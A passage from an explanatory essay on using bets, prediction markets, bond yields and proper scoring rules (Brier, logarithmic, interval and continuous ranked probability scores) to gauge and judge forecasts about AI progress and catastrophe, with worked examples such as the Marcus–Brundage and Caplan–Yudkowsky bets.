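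- Two are for experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Four are for the most exceptional people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

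The bettors will agree on a panel of judges to decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion and may take months. They are to consider what would be feasible with modest spending, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has tried it. Ten completely separate systems would not count.

In September 2026, Marcus put his own tally at "approximately zero" (Marcus (2026), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). He has a stake in the answer, and the number looks too low, at least for mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 250,000 pages, and the community around the proof checker Lean has verified it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI that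 can help to do this can probably translate ordinary proofs too. The pass mark is strict, though. AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, although all of them must build on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics. Marcus and Brundage added those details after Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about the task. Litt has since lost confidence in the limits of AI, and in August 2026 he conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a top journal (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*).

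The Riemann proof may not satisfy the discovery task. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months and that nobody has yet drawn new techniques from it. The guidance is a problem for Brundage because the task allows little or no human involvement.

The evidence on writing is weaker. Readers in one experiment found AI short stories more engaging than human ones, although they valued stories more when they thought a person had written them (CNN Indonesia, *Studi*, 2026). Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizes for work made with AI. At Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award in 2026, three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage. But these were short stories, and their authors often contributed a lot. One winner started with material from ChatGPT, then fixed its logic and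 changed the ending. For longer work, *Hurtling through 2026* considers whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired human one. Two AI models both answered that it could not yet do so.

The results on the other six tasks depend largely on how strictly the judges read words such as "reliably" and "bug-free". A lenient panel might already pass all six along with the proofs, while a strict one might pass hardly any. Even the lenient count would leave Brundage with seven, one short of what he needs, so he can't win without at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks.

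### What an accepted bet reveals

If both sides care only about money, accepting a bet puts a bound on each person's belief. By accepting, Remmelt implied that he thought the chance of a crash was above 16.7%, and Abramovitch implied that he thought it was below that. No one could have inferred their actual estimates, 25% and 4%, from the bet alone.

The bound that a bet places on a bettor's probability can be nearly useless. Brundage's acceptance implies that he put the chance of AI completing eight tasks above 91%, which is a striking claim. Marcus's implies only that he put it below 91%, as almost anyone would. When the bet was new, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, which makes his expected loss about $16,000. Marcus and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.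 His other forecasts are better evidence of those beliefs. *2025 in AI predictions* records his 2025 prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

Even the bound fails if a bettor wants something besides the money. Remmelt treated his bet as a hedge. He planned to give his winnings after a crash to someone who would organise communities to resist weakened AI companies, because he thought that would be a good time to do it. If he valued each dollar after a crash at $1.40, the bet would have broken even for him at a 12.5% chance of a crash, below the 16.7% that his acceptance seemed to imply. Brundage wanted a public test of views he had already stated, and someone with that motive may also accept poor odds. He and Marcus promised to donate their full stakes whoever won, so the result changes only which charities get the money.

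Refusals are even harder to interpret. A risk-averse person may bet only when the odds are well in their favor. Lost interest can also deter a bet. If Brundage had needed to hand his $20,000 to a neutral party for three years, he would have given up about $2,500 in interest at 4% a year, more than the $2,000 he could win.

People who make public offers also face adverse selection, meaning that the strangers who accept tend to know something about the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and offers anyone, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens. Half the interested strangers know nothing and always buy, and the other half know the outcome and buy only when the event will happen. A stranger then buys 60% of the time (50% + 50% × 20%), and the event happens in 20 / 60, or a third, of those cases. The forecaster therefore loses about 8 cents per ticket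 on average, even though the 20% estimate was right.

### Is a bet a tax on bullshit?

In 2012, the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet the television host Joe Scarborough on the US presidential election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published Silver's blog, objected. In response, the economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". He argued that betting costs more for people who don't believe what they are saying, so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

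Marcus has tried for years to get Elon Musk to bet on his own AI forecasts. In 2022 Musk said that AGI would probably exist by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks, four of which later reappeared in the bet with Brundage. Other people raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were little more than hunches. Musk did not reply. Marcus has since offered him $1 million twice, most recently over a claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and says Musk ignored both offers.

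Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believes. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that half a million dollars is "chump change" to him, so he had little to gain by winning, and accepting would have given his critics a much larger audience. The offer alone brought Marcus's newsletter nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours. Accepting would also have been weak evidence of Musk's beliefs, because losing a sum that would ruin most people would cost him almost nothing.

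The tax also falls on people who are sincere but mistaken, while people who talk nonsense can win money by luck. Anyone can avoid it by making claims too vague to bet on, or by declining to bet, as Musk did. The economist Noah Smith has objected that a bet need not reveal a belief, because it may offset another risk that the bettor faces, as Remmelt's did. Tabarrok's phrase works best for two people of similar means who are arguing about a specific claim. If one of them refused to bet at several different prices, that would be good reason to doubt that they meant what they said. A single refusal usually isn't, as the argument over Barnett and Besiroglu's offer showed.

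### Prediction markets

A prediction market, like those Hanson proposed, is a standing bet that anyone can join, and its latest price is a public estimate of the event's probability. Traders don't have to find an opponent or negotiate the odds, and they can leave early. If Remmelt had held a market ticket, he could have sold it when he lost confidence, although probably at a loss.

A market's price is less reliable when traders can make little money by correcting it. A Manifold market on the Barnett–Besiroglu bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, attracted 17 traders and stood at 8%. Suppose an expert knew that the right figure was 4%, but the people willing to buy at 8% had only $20 between them. The expert could sell them 250 tickets, each paying $1 if Matthew and Tamay won, and expect to make $10, which is little reward for an afternoon's research. Manifold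 mostly uses play money, which weakens the incentive further. Real money tends to go to races between companies. Struct's *AI industry downturn by December 31, 2026* lists $3.31 million of trading on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June, and $1.95 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month.

Traders must also forecast how someone will apply the rules, and markets on similar-sounding AI questions can have very different rules. The downturn market that Struct lists requires three conditions to be met within 90 days of one another, one of which is that the share price of a major hardware supplier falls to half its record high. Reports of a downturn alone do not count. *AI bubble pops in 2026* requires only a sustained 20% fall in seven large technology stocks, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that major financial media explicitly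 blame on an AI bubble. Neither market depends on the revenues that decided Remmelt's bet. A reader who saw all three prices without the rules might think the traders disagreed about AI, when they were forecasting different events.

Sometimes a bet's result depends on one person's opinion. In *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, traders gave a 96% chance that an AI would do one of Marcus's tasks, but the market's creator will judge the result and has ruled out letting Marcus decide. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how Marcus, or the panel for his bet with Brundage, would rule.

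In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that their resolution criteria keep surprising people. Markets have also been slow to offer conditional questions, such as what effect a new law would have, because they must refund everyone if the condition isn't met and because these questions attract fewer customers than sports. He expects AI forecasters to fill these gaps, since they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and will answer any question on request.

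## Betting on catastrophe and on distant dates

Someone who bets $100 that AI will kill everyone loses the money if they are wrong, but if they are right, nobody will be left to pay them or to spend the winnings. Better odds don't help, because no amount of money is useful after extinction. A pessimist's refusal to take such a bet is therefore not evidence of what they believe.

The economist Bryan Caplan gets round this by paying first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he explains that the pessimist then has extra money to spend before the predicted end, and the sceptic gets it back with a profit if the world survives.

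### How much the pessimist should repay

Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and repays k dollars after T years if the world still exists. The pessimist gives doom within that time a probability of p, and the sceptic gives it q. With an interest rate of r, a dollar paid in T years is worth 1 / (1 + r)^T dollars today, so:

pessimist's expected gain = 1 − (1 − p) × k / (1 + r)^T

sceptic's expected gain = (1 − q) × k / (1 + r)^T − 1

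Both expect to gain when

(1 + r)^T / (1 − q) < k < (1 + r)^T / (1 − p)

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 50% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The sceptic pays the pessimist $1 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum after ten years if there has been no catastrophe. At 4% interest, $1 grows to about $1.48 in that time, so both expect to gain if the repayment is between 1.48 / 0.99 and 1.48 / 0.5, or about $1.50 and $3.00. At $2, the pessimist expects to gain 32 cents in today's money and the sceptic 34 cents.

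The pessimist gains only by spending the dollar before the world ends. If they invest it at 4%, they will have $1.48 towards a $2 debt if the world survives, and worthless savings if it doesn't. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% should prefer the bank, because they would owe it $1.48 and no sceptic would accept less than $1.50. So on financial grounds, the bet suits only pessimists who can't borrow at that rate.

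### Caplan's bets

Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, given in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. If they appear to be, nobody may argue that everyone is living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

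Caplan sees this mainly as a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, will stay below 5.5%. At that rate, his $100 would have doubled by 2030 without the bet. If Yudkowsky cared only about the money and the real rate was 2%, he would break even at a 35% chance of doom. But Yudkowsky also wanted to bet because Caplan had never lost a public bet. He made Caplan announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

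In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, accepted the same terms for $250 now and $500 later. With less than four years left, Caplan's money will double much faster, and Colbourn's break-even probability at a 2% real rate is at least 46%. Caplan added that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is fairly weak evidence against their sincerity, because the pessimist in the example above should pay at most about 11.5% a year, and it is hard to find a lender who will charge that little, ask for no security and wait ten years for any payment.

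### The Grilo–Colbourn bet

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who had lost confidence in AI safety as a cause and wanted more money for animal welfare. Grilo describes the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, then in January 2028 they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice.

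Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year, so his main worry was that Colbourn might not pay. He expected shares to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €1 into €1.20 over the term. He therefore needed to receive, on average, 60% (1.20 / 2) of the repayment, and he expected about 90%. At the same 5% return, Colbourn would break even if the chance of doom were 40%, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay.

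Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. But he would have owed about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. Stein-Perlman was right that borrowing would have been cheaper, although a crypto loan would have put Colbourn's collateral at risk.

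Collateral was also a problem for the bet. One reader offered up to $10,000 if Colbourn secured the debt against something like a building, but Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house would probably be unenforceable. Holding the money in escrow with a neutral party would defeat the purpose because, as another commenter pointed out, someone who must lock up €20,000 to get €10,000 for PauseAI would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of their own.

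Without collateral, the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay. A commenter argued that someone who expects the world to end within four years, and thinks money might prevent it, should spend everything now and worry about the debt only if everyone survives. Colbourn answered that he put the probability of doom at perhaps 60%, and that this willingness to damage shared trust for short-term gain had caused the danger from AI. He valued his reputation more than the stake. Grilo found Colbourn's altruism reassuring, but a stranger would have less evidence that he could be trusted.

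Several readers doubted that early money would help Colbourn. He answered that PauseAI could do far more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived, and wanted to show publicly that he was serious. These are sensible reasons to accept the bet, but as with Remmelt's hedge, they mean that the 40% is not a reliable lower bound on his belief.

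### Betting on growth before the end

Pessimists and sceptics can also bet on events they expect before a catastrophe. Paul Christiano expects AI to speed up the economy before it becomes able to take over, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the takeover could come with little warning. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to bet on fast growth before the end of the world. He gave a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, provided that both men thought automation was the cause.

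It was hard to decide when Yudkowsky would win. Christiano suggested paying him once it looked as if the world would end before four such years could pass, for instance after a year of 50% growth that followed a year below 10%. He admitted it was "kind of unsatisfying" to settle the bet just before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions. If the world did not end, Yudkowsky would have to wait until 2045, and a later deadline would make it harder for him to win. Their actual bet was about the Mathematical Olympiad.

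Paying first would have helped here too, because nobody would have had to judge how near the end was. Christiano could have given Yudkowsky $1 and, ignoring interest, would have needed at least $4 back if the four fast years arrived.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has cleaner terms. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so the break-even probability is 20%. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level of a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and the per-person figure counts only humans. The bet settles as soon as official figures show the growth.

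The bet still can't settle if everyone dies first, which makes the terms more attractive to pessimists. Suppose someone assigns a 15% probability to fast growth, 30% to extinction without fast growth first, and 55% to neither. They should accept the bet, because they would win in 15 of the 70 cases in which anyone is left to pay, or about 21%.

Holden Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy drastically but is unsure in which direction, so his bet with Caplan includes both. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000. The lower threshold covers a catastrophe with survivors, but not extinction.

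Bets on distant dates tie up money, which is a problem even when nobody expects to die. A trader in Manifold's market on the Olympiad question thought the price was a bargain but complained that the bet would lock up his money for years. Suppose two people put up $1 between them for ten years, the winner takes the dollar, and either could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. The dollar would have grown to $1.48, so both expect to gain from betting only if their probabilities differ by more than 48 percentage points. The prices of long-dated bets can therefore stay wrong for years unless the market pays interest. MacAskill and Moll's group avoided tying up money by using no escrow and trusting one another to pay.

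### Interest rates as a bet on transformative AI

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the bond market already amounts to a huge bet on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is expected economic growth, σ is how strongly people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

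Chow and his colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will kill everyone. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, and higher rates for shorter timelines:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
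| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates by selling long-term government bonds short, as Christiano said he had done. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of a typical long-dated inflation-linked bond fund by about 60%. This trade fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice the danger. Borrowing works even then, because the borrower, like a pessimist who is paid first, can spend the money beforehand.

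The evidence for the formula is stronger for growth than for extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries to show that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. For extinction, they had to rely on cases such as Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

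### Why fast growth might not raise rates

One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if AI creates new goods that people badly want, people may save to afford them even if they expect to be rich.

Inequality could matter more than Chow and his colleagues thought. They argued that it would only dampen the effect, because asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI automates most human labour and the gains go to owners of risky assets. Workers who fear for their wages keep buying safe bonds, so the interest rate on them falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Although the model can't show that this will happen, it shows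 that low rates are compatible with investors expecting explosive growth.

Recent evidence also goes against the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the releases of major AI models, with 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 in the July 2026 version. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier. Over 15 trading days on each side of a release, changes this large would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. Over 30 days on each side, the overall result was not statistically significant.

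On the simple theory, investors reacted to good news about AI by expecting less growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. The average release would have cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an early version of the study. By 2026 Andrews and Farboodi were suggesting that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because AI progress seems to affect bonds with no direct connection to AI.

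Others explain the fall without assuming that investors expect less growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default. The investment firm PIMCO attributes about half of the fall to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That half is therefore weak evidence about the interest rates investors expect.

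*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the pattern even harder to interpret. Björkegren added models with freely downloadable weights, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models but rose by about as much around open ones, leaving almost no overall effect. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Because open and closed models use similar technology, yields probably don't just track how soon investors expect transformative AI.

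Low yields are therefore poor evidence that investors expect slow growth, because inequality and safer government debt could also keep rates low in a boom. They are better evidence that few investors expect extinction soon, since neither factor would lead someone who expected the world to end in ten years to lend money for 30.

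## Scoring probabilities and intervals

A stated probability is easier to judge than a bond yield, but scoring it takes a formula. The most obvious formula, a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is not proper, because forecasters gain by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80, and saying 0% would score higher still.

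### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Most forecasters use one of two proper scoring rules. Let q be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Brier score = (q − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Both scores are penalties here, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Some sources reverse the sign, and some add up the Brier penalty for both outcomes, which doubles it. The Brier score is the squared-gap penalty from the earlier discussion of imprecise probabilities.

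The proof that it is proper takes a few lines. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the penalty they expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p honestly gives the lowest expected penalty. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

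The two rules differ most when someone is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, raising a forecast from 99% to 100% barely increases the penalty for being wrong. Under the logarithmic score, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the penalty if the event fails to happen and subtracts only 0.009 if it happens. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) defends the infinite penalty for a wrong forecast made at 100% by comparing it to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Metaculus, which bases its scores on the logarithmic rule, avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

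The Brier score also barely rewards skill at forecasting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does moderately well on the 50% questions gets a better score, about 0.1. The Brier score is therefore a poor choice for questions about unlikely AI disasters.

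### Two forecasters on the same ten questions

Ana and Ben, both invented, forecast ten unrelated events in the AI industry. Ana is cautious and Ben is bold.

| Question | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Ana's Brier | Ben's Brier | Ana's log | Ben's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
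| 4 | No | 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 6 | No | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 7 | Yes | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 8 | No | 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 9 | No | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 10 | No | 60% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 4.61 |
| Average | | | | 0.116 | 0.107 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

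Both beat a forecaster who always says 50% and so averages 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score. Ben wins on the Brier score and Ana wins on the logarithmic score. If Ben had said 90% on question 10, he would have won on both.

Differences in logarithmic score correspond directly to betting returns. If Ben had sold tickets priced at his own probabilities and Ana had staked the Kelly fraction on each question in turn, her money would have grown by a factor of about 4.6, which is e raised to the difference between their total scores. She would have lost most of her money over the first nine questions, then multiplied the rest by 40 on the last.

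Ana and Ben should have picked a scoring rule before they started. Metaculus warns that once the results are known, people can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Scoring an interval

For an interval, let α be the probability that the forecaster leaves outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval.

interval score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside

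Lower is again better. With 80% intervals, 2/α is 10, so each point by which the outcome misses the interval costs ten times as much as a point of width. Suppose two forecasters predict a model's score on a benchmark:

| 80% interval | If the result is 62 | If the result is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 | 20 + 10 × 12 = 140 | 20 |
| 20 to 70 | 50 | 50 |

The narrow interval scores better whenever the result is between 27 and 53. Outside that range, the forecaster takes a large penalty for being too sure.

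The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one point adds 1 to the penalty, but subtracts 10 if the result is above the new top. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a higher result, so the best top is the forecaster's 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best bottom is the 10th percentile.

Counting how many intervals contain the outcome can't replace the formula, because a forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by giving eight extremely wide intervals and two extremely narrow ones. Checking the average width as well doesn't solve this. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for making 95% intervals. All three covered the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals,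 3.79 wide on average, had a worse interval score (10.64) than one with an average width of 4.00 (9.55). Its average was lower because its intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

Interval scores are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so averaging them across different quantities can mislead. The earlier interval for the number of customer service representatives, 1.8 to 2.7 million, adds 900,000 to the score for its width alone and would dominate an average that included benchmark questions. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore apply the formula to the logarithms of the endpoints and the outcome, which works for any quantity that is always above zero. Among the AI models they tested, GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained the answer slightly less often than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%), but GPT-5.1 scored better because its intervals were closer to the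 outcomes.

### Scoring a full distribution

A full distribution implies a probability for every threshold: that the benchmark result will be at most 40, at most 41, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score works out the Brier score at each threshold and adds them all up. Writing F(y) for the forecast probability that the result is at most y:

continuous ranked probability score = the area under (F(y) − x(y))²

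where x(y) is 1 if the result turned out to be at most y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster thinks 40 and 60 are equally likely and rules out everything else, and the result is 62. For values below 40, the forecast probability that the result is at or below that value is 0%, which is correct and adds nothing to the score. From 40 to 60 the probability is 50%, which adds 0.25 per point, or 5 in total. From 60 to 62 it is 100%, which is wrong and adds 1 per point, or 2 in total. Above 62 it is still 100%, which is now correct, so the score is 7.

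If the forecaster had named only the number 50, the score would have been 12, because for a single number the formula reduces to the size of the error. The score can therefore be used to compare someone who gives a whole distribution with a pundit who gives one figure. It also gives credit for near misses. A logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster put on the exact result, so a forecaster who put a high probability on 61 gets no credit for being close when the answer is 62.

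The same method can score a forecast of a date before the event happens. The forecaster who gave a 10% chance that the number of representatives would fall below 1 million by 2032, and a 50% chance by 2045, has made a separate forecast for every year. If the number is still above 1 million at the end of 2032, the penalty for that year is 0.1² = 0.01. Stopping the sum at a year chosen in advance also makes it possible to score the forecast even though the forecaster gave a 15% chance to "never".

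### Drawing and reading a calibration table

To draw a calibration table, choose a few bands of probability before looking at the outcomes, sort the forecasts into them, and compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. This invented table covers 200 forecasts:

| Average forecast | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
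| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal on a graph of observed frequency against forecast probability. This forecaster's points are too high on the left and too low on the right, the usual sign of overconfidence. Some of the gaps could be luck. If 70% were the right probability, a result of 24 or fewer out of 40 would be fairly common. But if 90% were the right probability, a result of 30 or fewer out of 40 would occur only about once in 200 tries, so this forecaster should be slower to say 90%.

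MacKay shows that the average Brier score of a table like this splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each band's frequency and f. Miscalibration, which MacKay calls "reliability", is the average squared gap between each band's forecast and its frequency. Both averages weight every forecast equally. Here f is 44.5%, so the score is 0.247 − 0.052 + 0.007 = 0.202. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.195.

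Most of this forecaster's skill is therefore resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gave 44.5% to all 200 events would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and would score 0.247.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better forecaster has the worse calibration. There are 100 cardinals, and one will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster's calibration table looks worse, because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. But the second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and the better logarithmic score (0.032 against 0.056), where lower is better on both.

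### How scores mislead

Forecasters can improve their average score by answering easy questions. If Ben adds 90 questions with nearly certain answers, such as whether Nvidia will still exist next week, his average Brier score falls from 0.107 to about 0.011 without any gain in skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations. Weather forecasters try to correct for difficulty by measuring improvement over a simple reference forecast, but this correction can make a proper rule improper, at least when there are few forecasts.

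Forecasters who choose their own questions can also avoid the ones they would get wrong, so a fair comparison uses only questions that both sides answered. This restriction can change a ranking. In a 2024 Metaculus tournament, one AI system ranked 40th among the competing systems but first when Metaculus compared each system with professional forecasters on shared questions. This was partly because the system had given the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning an award that it won, and the professionals had not forecast that question.

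The choice of question topics also matters. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. A high score on those questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting developments in AI.

Someone who forecasts a week before the deadline knows far more than someone who forecast a year earlier. Metaculus deals with this by averaging scores over the whole time a question is open. Its Peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of everyone else's, and forecasters get zero for the period before their first forecast. Those who expect to beat the others therefore have a reason to start early.

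A subtler timing problem affects questions such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the deadline. Most questions about AI milestones have the same form. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before the answer arrived, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. If a landing came early, only their high forecasts would count, and if nobody landed, their later, lower forecasts would partly offset the poor scores from the early ones. Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone a score of zero for each day between an early answer and the planned closing date.

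Prizes for first place distort forecasts in a different way, by rewarding gambling. Suppose 50 questions all depend on whether AI progress slows down, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster averages over both cases and gets a middling score. A gambler who assumes there will be no slowdown has a 50% chance of a very good score, and with enough gamblers, one of them will probably win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring his answers to maximise his chance of winning. MacKay, a mathematician who won his department's contest on the 2010 football World Cup, thinks he was probably lucky. His average Brier score beat the runner-up's by 0.002 over 64 matches, but he would have wanted a margin of about 0.02.

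### How many questions are enough?

Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to every event on a list, another gives 80%, and one of them is right about the chances. Each event that happens puts the 80% forecaster ahead by 0.05 on the Brier score (0.04 against 0.09), and each that doesn't puts that forecaster behind by 0.15 (0.64 against 0.49). So the 80% forecaster wins if more than three-quarters of the events happen. If 80% is right and there are ten events, the 80% forecaster has only a 68% chance of winning.

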